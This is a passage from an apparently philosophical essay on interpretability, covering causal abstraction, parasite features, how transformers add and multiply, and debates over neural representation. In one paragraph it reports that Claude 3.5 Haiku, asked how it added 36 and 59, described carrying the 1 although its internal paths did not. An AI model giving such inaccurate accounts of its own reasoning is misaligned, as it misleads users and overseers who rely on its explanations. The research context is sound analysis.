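A network that has simply memorized the 64 products shows how such a mapping could work. Its activations are different for every input, so someone who builds a mapping can label each pattern with the values that the algorithm would have computed. The pattern for 7 × 7 gets the label "sum 21, third partial product 28". The intervention calls for a sum of 6 with a third partial product of 28. No input produces that combination, so any unused pattern can have that label. The person who builds the mapping picks a pattern that leads to the output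 34, and by assumption there is one. The experiment then succeeds, although the network never adds 6 and 28. The addition took place when someone built the mapping. (The memory chip is safe from this trick only because it has no way to output 34.)

Sutter and colleagues liken this to an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples without capturing any general pattern. They also tested whether training could find such mappings, and on the hierarchical equality task a flexible mapping reached over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy with a network whose connections were still random.

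A second experiment used small language models from a series called Pythia. Given a text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an inner variable that records the order in which the names recur. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm almost perfectly to models with random connections, which can't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so the problem extends beyond the cases it covers. In the largest model tested, mappings limited to rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training.

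Researchers had already run into a similar problem with probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many poorly controlled probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones.

### Accepting the result

One could accept that the network implements every algorithm the theorem allows. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to treat causal abstraction under some redescription as sufficient for implementation, not just necessary, because they think a causal explanation identifies what would change an outcome and how someone could control it. Even a contrived mapping does this, because it specifies which change in activations would change the sum to 6. They admit that the necessary changes may be too complex for anyone to make.

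They also show how permissive this view is with a circuit for the equality task. One part of the circuit tests whether the first pair matches, but no other part uses the result. Another part computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. Under a suitable redescription, the algorithm that tests each pair and compares the results is still an abstraction of this circuit.

The same thing can happen with multiplication. Suppose someone puts an idle adder beside the memory chip and connects it to the inputs but not to the output. To "set the sum to 6", a researcher has to both fix the adder's output at 6 and replace the chip's table with one that gives 6 plus the third partial product. The new table gives 34 for 7 × 7, but the researcher had to do the addition to write the table.

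If this device implements the same algorithm as the multiplier, implementing the algorithm doesn't explain what subtasks were supposed to explain. Breaking a carry wire in the multiplier's first row makes 7 × 7 come out as 45, while breaking the corresponding wire in the idle adder changes no answer. An engineer needs to know about this difference to explain a wrong output, even if a definition of implementation leaves it out.

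Geiger and colleagues understand why people resist calling such a circuit an implementation. They attribute this resistance to a further aim of explanation, predicting what a system will do in untested cases.

### Allowing only linear mappings

Another reply is to allow only simple mappings. In a *linear* mapping, such as a rotation, each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, so the mapping can't hold a separate entry for every input. The restriction also makes sense because neurons typically start by taking a weighted sum of the activations they receive, so they can easily use information in this form. Sutter and colleagues suggest limiting the search to linear mappings when there is reason to think a network stores the relevant information linearly.

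Some networks store variables in ways that a linear search could miss. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activations and its position in the pattern's magnitude. In 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large language model.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also find variables that a network doesn't use. The argument depends on two directions in the space of activations. Let *d* be the activation along a direction that records a feature of the input but doesn't affect the output, so that *d* is 1 when the input has the feature and 0 when it doesn't. Let *t* be the activation along a direction that does affect the output, and suppose *t* is 0 whether or not the input has the feature.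 Copying *d* from a run with the feature into a run without it doesn't change the output. Copying *t* doesn't change it either, because *t* is 0 in both runs.

Suppose a search selects the mixtures *d* + *t* and *d* − *t*, which are the same kind of rotation as before. Both mixtures are 0 in the first run and 1 in the second. If the researcher moves only *d* + *t*, the first run then has *d* + *t* = 1 and *d* − *t* = 0, so *d* and *t* are both ½. The intervention has raised *t* to ½, although *t* was 0 in both runs. If this changes the output, the network will appear to use the feature.

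Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that if a network has two directions like these and its activations are far enough apart along them, some linear mapping can connect the two. Under stricter assumptions, a rotation is enough.

To test this, they made up a rule that no competent language model would follow: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman are". They allowed the mapping to stretch and tilt two of the rotated axes, which made it slightly more flexible than a rotation. Under this mapping, a Pythia model appeared to contain a variable for the subject's gender that controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

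Unlike that variable, the one in their other example is plausible. To add two-digit numbers, a language model might use a variable that records whether the ones digits produce a carry. If so, a researcher could run the model on 27 + 64, replace the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and get 81 instead of 91. Earlier searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible mapping found one.

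Further checks suggested that the model did not rely on the apparent carry variable. The direction that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that shifted the answer by ten. When Sutter and colleagues removed both directions from the model's activations, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. If the ones digits are random, 45 percent of such sums involve a carry, so removing a carry that the model relied on should have lowered accuracy far more. They note that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this result is strong evidence but not proof. The model might also have a real carry variable in a form that linear mappings can't find.

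A researcher who finds a variable in a network should therefore also disable it and see whether the network still does the task. In the multiplier, where the result is known, cutting the carry wire spoils exactly the four answers that depend on it.

### Predicting what happens with new inputs

Geiger and colleagues mainly hope that explanations will predict behavior in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces, and someone explains this by saying that the child tests each pair and compares the results. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the explanation implies that the child should succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation holds for shapes and faces at most.

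For a neural network, a researcher can check whether the mapping still works on inputs that weren't used to find it. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, which counts against the mapping. But new examples of the same kind aren't a demanding test. Flexible mappings did well on new sentences with familiar names, and the mappings that found parasite features also worked on examples outside their training data.

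A more ambitious use of the mapping is to predict when the *network* will be right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods uses interventions to check whether an algorithm's main variables play their causal role on a particular input, and predicts a correct answer if they do. The other reads the values of those variables and predicts from them. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both predicted whether the model would be right better than methods that ignored the causal role of the features they used.

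In one such task, a model must say whether a price lies between two others. The unfamiliar versions give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues interpret the results to mean that models tend to be right when they have fitted the new input into an algorithm they already use. Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings, so their success is also some evidence that such mappings often find variables that matter, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular variable is genuine.

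A contrived mapping like the one for the memorized products can't help with such predictions, because it only lists a label for each pattern of activations its builder has considered. Describing a part as an adder lets us predict what it will do in a new use, and that use can prove the description wrong. Suppose we take the first row out of the multiplier and use it to total the scores from two rounds of a game, with up to 3 points in one round and up to 7 in the other. If the row adds, it will always give the right total. The memory with 17 correct entries worked perfectly in the multiplier, but it will fail when a player scores 3 and then 4.

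## Addition inside trained neural networks

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a network that multiplies four-digit numbers. The network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly. A second network with the same design, trained on the same problems, got only about 1 percent right, so comparing the two might show what the successful one had learned.

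Both networks are *transformers*, the design behind today's language models. A transformer handles text as a row of *tokens*, such as words or digits, and has a set of activations at each token's position. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions, and then a block of neurons called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the model normally outputs the highest-scoring one.

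### Column totals in a network that multiplies

Both networks have two layers, with four attention heads per layer. The failed network learned only from problems and answers. The successful one started with texts that included worked steps, and the researchers removed more of the steps at each stage until only problems and answers remained. For 12 × 34, the steps would give the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408.

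Bai and colleagues describe multiplication one column at a time. If we number the digits from the right, starting at 0, the total for column *k* is

*t*ₖ = (the sum of all products *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from column *k* − 1.

The last digit of *t*ₖ is a digit of the answer, and the rest of *t*ₖ is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

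When the researchers changed one input digit at a time, each digit of the successful network's answer responded to the input digits it depends on. In the failed network, the middle digits did not respond to some of the input digits they should depend on. Linear probes also recovered the column totals from second-layer activations much more accurately in the successful network.

Attention patterns suggest where the totals come from. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number, so the network can store their product at that position. Heads in the second layer then attend to the positions that hold the products needed for a column's total. These products correspond to the outputs of the multiplier's nine AND gates. Nothing in this account corresponds to the first adder row, which adds two whole partial products. This is a little surprising, because the worked steps in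 the training texts included whole partial products and their sums.

The attention patterns don't show where the network multiplies. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit. This average can identify the pair of digits, but it isn't yet their product.

The column totals that the probes found also can't pass carries along as an adder row does, because they are in the second and last layer, where no later position can attend to them. For each new digit of the answer, the network has only the stored products and the digits it has already output, so it apparently recomputes the carry every time.

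Bai and colleagues report no interchange intervention on a column total, which would help test whether this network adds up columns. Such a test might replace a total of 10 with a total of 17 from another problem. If the network uses the total, the digit at that position should change from 0 to 7. Without a test like this, the evidence is open to the objection about loose wires, since a probe can read a value that the network doesn't use.

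Another experiment by Bai and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that the first successful network uses column totals. They trained a new network without worked steps, but gave it the extra goal of predicting the column totals from two of its second-layer heads. It reached 99 percent accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled those of the first network, though one head attended to all the necessary digits at once. So learning column totals helps a network learn to multiply.

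Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the lowest two digits of the answer and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. A 12-layer network failed in the same way. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, since these middle digits depend on many pairs of input digits spread across the text.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the long distances come from writing the digits in a single row. When the digit products are arranged in a grid, each step involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. The 3-bit multiplier supports this view of the task, since each of its adders passes its carry to the next. But language models receive their digits in a row, so Bai and colleagues could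 still be right about why multiplication is hard for transformers to learn.

### Two paths to 95

Most language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, and their results combine to give 95. Researchers traced these paths using *features*, which are patterns of activation that people can often label. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

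This method can be exact even though one path is only approximate. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is the true sum. The method doesn't need a carry, but when someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. Its explanation was therefore poor evidence of what happened inside it.

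The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in text with no plus sign. It responds in a table of astronomical measurements where a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It also responds in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes the same last digit here as it does in written sums, much as the first adder row could total the scores in a game.

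The model can also add as a step towards multiplying. Given the expression (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9", but other features that respond to the type of expression lead it to use the 9 in the multiplication. This is the closest example in these studies to an adder inside a multiplier. The evidence comes mainly from a graph of how features influence one another, so it is weaker than the evidence from the experiment with the journal.

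The word "adder" fits the whole arrangement better than it fits any single feature in it. The feature for 6 and 9, for example, is more like one entry in a memorized addition table.

### Adding angles

Researchers had already found an unusual way of adding in much smaller networks. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task to study *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. They concluded that the networks turned numbers into angles and added the angles using trigonometric identities such as

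cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the work that followed. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found that some transformers use a rival method, the Pizza, for the same task. The Pizza uses the direction halfway between the two clock hands, which is half the combined angle, so it has to double that angle. Yip and colleagues (2024) found that neurons do the doubling in a way that resembles numerical integration. Some researchers still hope for a single account, and *Beyond the Readout* (2026) cites a paper by McCracken and colleagues (2025) about "a universal abstract algorithm" for modular addition.

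Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

They found that the activations for a number fit what they call a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with four circles. Increasing the number by 1 moves it along the line and around each circle. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 has 36 at position 6 and 59 at position 9, and adding their angles gives position 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the result is 95. Bai and colleagues' successful network represents digits in a similar way, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another.

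To test whether a model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum *a*′ + *b* and replaced the activations for *a*′ with the values that the helix formula gives for *a*. If the formula captures what the model uses, the score for the answer *a* + *b* should go up. In GPT-J, it went up by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations for *a*. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. To check that the formula wasn't too flexible, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and it had no relevant effect.

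The helix doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. In tasks such as multiplying by 1.5, a general-purpose summary of the activations worked better.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers. When the researchers held all but one percent of the neurons at their average activations, the model still solved 80 percent of the problems.

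This is strong evidence that part of GPT-J adds, because its inputs stand for *a* and *b*, its output stands for *a* + *b*, and later layers use that output. There is less evidence that it uses the Clock method. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to combine the two helices, but they couldn't isolate that step, which defines the Clock method.

They also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found an apparent carry variable in the same model, but the model didn't seem to rely on it. Adding by turning dials doesn't require a carry, so a model that adds this way could do without one.

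*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a division of labor similar to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded instead, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules with no single procedure behind them.

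They tested all four basic operations on numbers that each model treats as one token, which for the smaller Llama go up to 1,000. To find the components that mattered, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its value from another problem. The components they selected accounted for 96 percent of the smaller Llama's performance when the output of every other component was set to its average. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough.

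Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one relevant neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180, and another type of rule applies when the first number is even. Some neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern, while others pass information to later layers. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they give 158 the highest total score.

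Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of rule. They then silenced all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The models often still answer correctly without one rule because several others support the same answer. In Pythia, silencing 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied to a problem brought accuracy close to zero.

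They also asked why the smaller Llama makes mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of relevant rules doesn't explain the mistakes. But in the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less in total.

Both this study and Kantamneni and Tegmark's cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums of 5, 15, 25 and so on follows the rule "the answer ends in 5", but it also detects one position on a dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons that matter most in GPT-J respond at regular intervals like this.

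The two accounts differ over whether the neurons depend on a shared representation of the sum. If they do, changing that representation from 95 to 72 should change the output of every neuron that uses it to match 72. If each neuron instead detects its pattern from the two inputs in its own way, a researcher would have to change the neurons one by one. The helix for the sum in GPT-J is evidence for a shared representation, at least in that model.

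Nikankin and colleagues caution that people defined the types of rule, so these may not be the types that matter most in the network. They also note that all the models in the study can put several digits in one token, and that a model with a separate token for each digit might add differently.

### A binary adder without carries

A much smaller network makes it easier to see how a system can add without full adders. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network with 422 parameters that adds two 8-bit numbers and ignores any final carry. Its author expected to find neurons acting as logic gates and arranged into full adders, but the network works differently.

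Many neurons in its first layer compute a weighted sum of the input bits. The weights double from one place to the next, like place values, and corresponding bits of the two numbers have nearly equal weights. Each of these neurons can therefore add two whole numbers in one step. Engineers call a device that turns bits into a single quantity like this a *digital-to-analog converter*.

The network then has to turn the sum back into bits. As a number increases, each bit of its binary numeral switches between 0 and 1 at regular intervals. The activations of the first-layer neurons rise and fall in waves at similar intervals as the sum increases, and later layers combine and sharpen these waves.

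The same method would work for the first adder row. With inputs of 3 and 7, the sum is 10, and the remainders give the output bits:

| Output bit | Repeats every | Bit is 1 when the remainder is | Remainder for 10 | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eights | 16 | 8 to 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Fours | 8 | 4 to 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Twos | 4 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ones | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1010, the same as when the row uses half adders and a full adder, but there is no carry that could be lost.

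The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from the weights, which are few enough to print on a page. During training, the author repeatedly rounded weights that were already close to simple values, which made the doubling easier to see. The author also gave the first layer an unusual activation function shaped like one cycle of a wave, which probably made this solution easier to learn. The network still solved every input combination the author tried, so it passes the test for an adder at least as well as a chain of full adders would.

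### Looking for a carry

Some networks need something like a carry to add. *PLOT* (2026) describes a *recurrent* network, one that reads its input step by step and passes a set of activations from each step to the next. The network adds two 4-bit numbers column by column, starting with the lowest bits, and outputs a bit of the sum at each step. It gives the right answer for all 256 pairs.

Only 16 activations pass from one column to the next. If a researcher stops the network after two columns and replaces all 16 with their values from a run on another pair of numbers, the network will continue as if it had been adding a third pair, with the low bits of the second pair and the high bits of the first. The network adds every pair correctly, so the remaining bits of the sum must be correct for the third pair. Those bits depend on the low bits only through the carry, so the 16 activations must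 contain the carry in some form.

This argument doesn't show that the carry is a separate variable, because the activations may contain other information. *PLOT* uses the four carries as targets in a method for locating variables inside a network.

Counting is a simple kind of addition. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then output the same number. In one version of the task, the recurrent networks developed a count that rises during the input and falls during the output, and they stop when it reaches 0. Register N in Block's multiplication program also counts down to 0.

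Grant and colleagues found this count using interchange interventions on directions in the activation space. Individual neurons were much less informative than these directions. In one network, the activations of two neurons closely followed the count, but copying both from another run produced the predicted behavior in only 40 percent of cases. Interventions on the count failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, so the count behaves like a graded quantity rather than a perfectly discrete symbol.

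In a version of the task with identical input and output tokens, a more flexible linear mapping fitted two programs, each with over 95 percent accuracy. One keeps a single count that goes up and then down. The other counts the input and output separately and stops when the counts are equal. The first program's count is the difference between the second program's two counts, and a linear mapping can subtract, so we can't tell from this result which program the network uses.

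Two-layer transformers solved the counting task without keeping a running count. When Grant and colleagues replaced all of a transformer's first-layer activations at the latest position with activations from another run, the transformer behaved as before in about 96 percent of cases. These transformers reread the text at every step, in effect adding 1 for each input token and subtracting 1 for each output token. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer can update a running total only once per layer, so a shallow one can't keep a running count over a long text. The same limit would keep Bai and colleagues' two-layer network from passing a carry along many columns.

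The evidence for carries in language models is mixed. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines models as they add several numbers. The models' activations cluster by the next digit of the answer, and layers within each cluster correspond to the incoming carry. But this arrangement doesn't show that the models use it to add.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tried to change carries by intervening on a set of activation directions that seemed to represent them. The results didn't support a simple causal account, though according to the paper this doesn't show that the carry information is absent. Replacing a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another version of the model had a clearer effect on the answer, particularly when the reasoning was complete. For a model that writes out its steps, a carry may be easier to find in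 the text than in the activations.

### The task and the algorithm

All these systems add, or nearly do, but in different ways. In Marr's terms, "adder" describes a system at the computational level, while carrying from column to column, turning dials, and combining an estimate with a last digit describe it at the algorithmic level. Evidence that a network doesn't use one of these algorithms is therefore not evidence that it doesn't add.

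The proof that the 3-bit multiplier multiplies would still hold if both rows added by converting their inputs to a single quantity and reading the bits from waves. But explaining a fault requires knowing how the system adds, because the effect of a broken part depends on the method.

Suppose two machines both answer 85 for 36 + 59. The first adds column by column but drops the carry from the ones column. The second combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but its estimate is 10 too low, so it picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to 82 instead of 92. To tell the machines apart, we need another sum, such as 32 + 53. It involves no carry, so the first machine correctly answers 85, while the second answers 75.

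Replacing a part's inputs or output can show that it adds, but finding out how it adds requires intervening on something between them, such as a carry or a dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is strongest for the inputs and output, so it supports the claim that the part is an adder more strongly than the claim that it uses the Clock algorithm.

### When a set of rules is an adder

A bag of heuristics can be an adder if its overlapping rules together give the correct sum for every input in the relevant range. A memory with all 32 correct answers can replace the first adder row, and the rules should qualify by the same standard.

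Nikankin and colleagues might object that this makes it too easy to count as an adder. They contrast heuristics with a genuine algorithm, which should be more robust. That contrast is important, but it concerns how far the ability extends. Someone who knows the column method can add numbers of any length, while a set of rules for numbers up to 1,000 gives no reason to expect correct sums beyond that. So it could be true that a set of rules adds numbers up to 1,000, even if it is not true that it adds numbers of any size.

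By this standard, none of Kantamneni and Tegmark's three models is strictly an adder, even for numbers up to 99. Llama 3.1 8B is close, with 98 percent of its sums correct. GPT-J gets nearly one in five wrong. We can still call GPT-J an unreliable adder if its wrong answers make sense as failures to add, as the wrong answers of the multiplier with the broken wire did, but we can't tell whether they do from the error rate alone.

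*AI-rithmetic* (2026) provides similar evidence for much longer numbers. It finds that leading language models add less accurately as numbers get longer, and that most of their mistakes are of two types. In a *misalignment error*, the model shifts one of the numbers into the wrong columns. In a *close carry error*, it carries when the digits in a column add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. These errors account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

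As with the broken multiplier, the mistakes form a pattern only if we read the output as an attempt at a sum. They cluster where the digits add up to 9 or 10, which suggests that the network estimates whether to carry, because a small error in the estimate matters most there. A broken carry wire would lose the carry from 9 + 9 just as easily as the one from 5 + 5.

The paper finds that close carry errors are largely consistent with a model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability *p*. If a problem has *n* close carries, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent and 20 close carries, this is about 82 percent. A network can therefore handle nearly every column correctly and still become unreliable on long numbers, so it is better described as an adder with unreliable carries than as a system that can't add.

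Another test is to put a part to a new use. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out which algorithms it used. They then copied its attention heads and MLPs into a larger network, which they trained on 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. The larger network answered accurately and used the copied parts for both operations. Further training could have changed those parts, so this isn't as clean a test as moving the first adder row to a new circuit. But if the copied parts had been useful only for the original network's training examples, the larger network probably wouldn't have used them for subtraction.

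## Networks whose parts have no separate subtasks

A network may have no part that performs a subtask. The memory chip that stores all 64 products, for example, multiplies by looking up the answer. A language model can't store an answer for every possible text, but it might still turn inputs into outputs in a way that doesn't break down into smaller tasks. If so, a researcher who tested its parts for subtasks would find none, however good the tests were.

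Ramsey thought that connectionist models were mostly like this, at least as people explained them in 2007.

### Detectors and relays

Ramsey's argument from subtasks supports inner representations only in systems that we explain by dividing their task into subtasks. He thinks explanations of classical, symbol-processing models divide the task this way and explanations of connectionist models usually don't. *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, 2009) reports that Ramsey finds two notions of representation in connectionist work and rejects both.

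On the *receptor* notion, a hidden unit (a neuron between the input and the output) represents whatever it reliably responds to. A network that learns to tell mines from rocks, for example, may have a unit that responds mainly to mines. Ramsey answers that responding reliably makes the unit a link in a causal chain, like a relay switch, but gives us no reason to call it a representation. On the *tacit* notion, the whole network represents what it knows, because its connections together let it produce the right outputs. Ramsey answers that this is only a disposition. A rubber band is disposed to return to its original length, and nobody says it represents that length. He concludes that cognitive science is undergoing a "revolution in reverse", away from representations and back towards behaviorism.

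A small network suggests that the same device can be both a relay and a representation. Its inputs *x* and *y* are bits, its single hidden unit computes *h* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), and its output is *x* + *y* − 2*h*.

When both inputs are 0, the hidden unit and the output are 0 too. When only one input is 1, the hidden unit stays at 0 and the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

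Considered alone, the hidden unit is a relay that switches on when both inputs are on. But *h* is also the carry from adding *x* and *y*. The carry is worth 2, so subtracting 2*h* from their total leaves the sum bit. If the network also sent *h* to the next column, it would be a half adder. The unit is more than a relay because we can divide the network's task and say which part the unit performs.

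Ramsey could accept this, since he objects to calling a unit a representation merely because it responds to something. That objection is still a good one. But his contrast no longer holds as a general claim about neural networks, because researchers have since found networks that contain intermediate results. GPT-J builds a representation of a sum in its middle layers and uses it in later ones, which fits the definition of an input-output representation.

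Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, writing before that work, gave a different reply. They argue that connectionist networks have the other kind of representation Ramsey accepts, the kind that belongs to a model. Ramsey's example is someone who draws a family tree with names and arrows and uses it to work out relationships they hadn't been told about. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on a similar problem, and it inferred family relationships it hadn't been trained on. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez say that the relations among the network's hidden patterns match the relations among the relatives. If such a match makes the drawing a model of the family, it should make the patterns a model too.

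Ramsey had considered this type of evidence, which comes from statistical analysis of how hidden patterns cluster. He objected that clusters show what a network represents only if we already assume that its hidden units represent something. The reply is that he looks at one pattern at a time. A single name on the family tree isn't much of a representation either, and what matters is that the whole set of relations matches.

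This seems right about models, but the relations among hidden patterns could match those in a family without affecting any of the network's answers. A researcher could test for this by moving the pattern for one person to another branch of the family. If the network's answers about that person's cousins changed to fit the new branch, its answers would depend on the match.

Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez also argue that if a representation has to stand for something to a cognitive agent, classical models fail the job description challenge too. They think either argument is enough to remove Ramsey's contrast.

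Neither argument shows that a network has subtasks. A family tree is a model of a family, but no part of the drawing performs a task. So a network could have inner representations without having any part whose contribution we could describe as a smaller task.

### Cells that respond to everything

The philosopher Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, doubts that brains divide into parts of this kind. He calls the view he opposes *algorithmic homuncularism*. It makes two claims about how a brain carries out an algorithm:

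- Each content in the algorithm has a vehicle of its own, physically separate from the others. Burnston calls this *injective mapping*.
- Each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal relation between those vehicles. He calls this *causal isomorphism*.

The multiplier satisfies both. Each bit has its own wire, and each carry passes from one adder to the next. Burnston thinks many philosophers and neuroscientists expect the same of the brain, and his main example is the philosopher Nicholas Shea's work.

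His evidence comes from recordings of single cells in primates. Neuroscientists have traditionally compared a cell's firing rate with the conditions of an experiment, and taken the cell to represent whichever condition explained most of the variation. But in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, many cells show *mixed selectivity*, meaning that their firing depends on several conditions at once, so the cells can't be sorted into groups that each represent a single condition.

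Researchers therefore study the whole population. If they record from 100 cells, the firing rates at any moment define a point in a space with 100 dimensions. Principal components analysis finds the few directions in this space along which the points vary most. During a trial, the point moves along a path that depends on what the animal sees and has to do. Burnston holds that these paths explain the animal's behavior. Every cell contributes to them without having a separate job.

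This is a strong argument against looking for subtasks in separate groups of cells, but a weaker one against a broader idea of a part. Two directions in the same space can carry different quantities even if every cell mixes them, and later cells can respond to one quantity and not the other. Burnston accepts something close to this. He still believes in vehicles, but he distinguishes them by how different features of the task affect the population's activity. He denies that separate vehicles act on one another step by step, as an algorithm requires.

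Principal components analysis can't settle that question, because it ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them, which may differ greatly from how much they affect behavior. Burnston's conclusion rightly depends on whether these analyses describe how the population works.

Researchers can intervene in an artificial network to find out. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models represent structured inputs as pairs of *fillers* and *roles*. In 7 + −6 * 3, for example, the filler 7 has the role of first number. The paper's formula assigns a list of numbers to each filler and each role. For each pair, it multiplies every entry in the filler's list by every entry in the role's list. It then adds up the results for all the pairs and applies one linear transformation to the total.

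When they replaced the representations of the input in every layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b with values from this formula, the model did almost as well as before on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. The largest loss was about 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. They could also exchange one pair for another. For example, the model should answer −14 when given −2 + 3 * −4. After they subtracted the contribution of the 3 and added that of an 8 in the same role, it should answer −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit in all six tasks was 90.3 percent.

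Each of these edits changes every number in the representation, so no group of neurons is the vehicle for the 3, and Burnston is right about this network in that respect. But the 3 still has a separable effect on what the model does.

The result provides much less evidence about subtasks. A person would probably answer −2 + 3 * −4 by first computing the product, −12, but the experiment doesn't involve −12. It edits the representation of the *input* throughout the network, and the model then behaves as if it had received a different problem. The memory chip would behave the same way if someone changed its input from 3 to 6. McCoy and colleagues say they studied the structure of the representations, not how the network produces them, and they leave open how later parts of the network process them.

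In another test, they fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as a particular number in a particular position, and then checked whether it could handle them. In five of the six tasks, the formula did much better than a model that guesses where the unfamiliar fillers belong. Arithmetic was again the exception, so GPT-OSS may represent "7 as the first number" as a single unit instead of combining a 7 with a position.

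### Taking the weights apart

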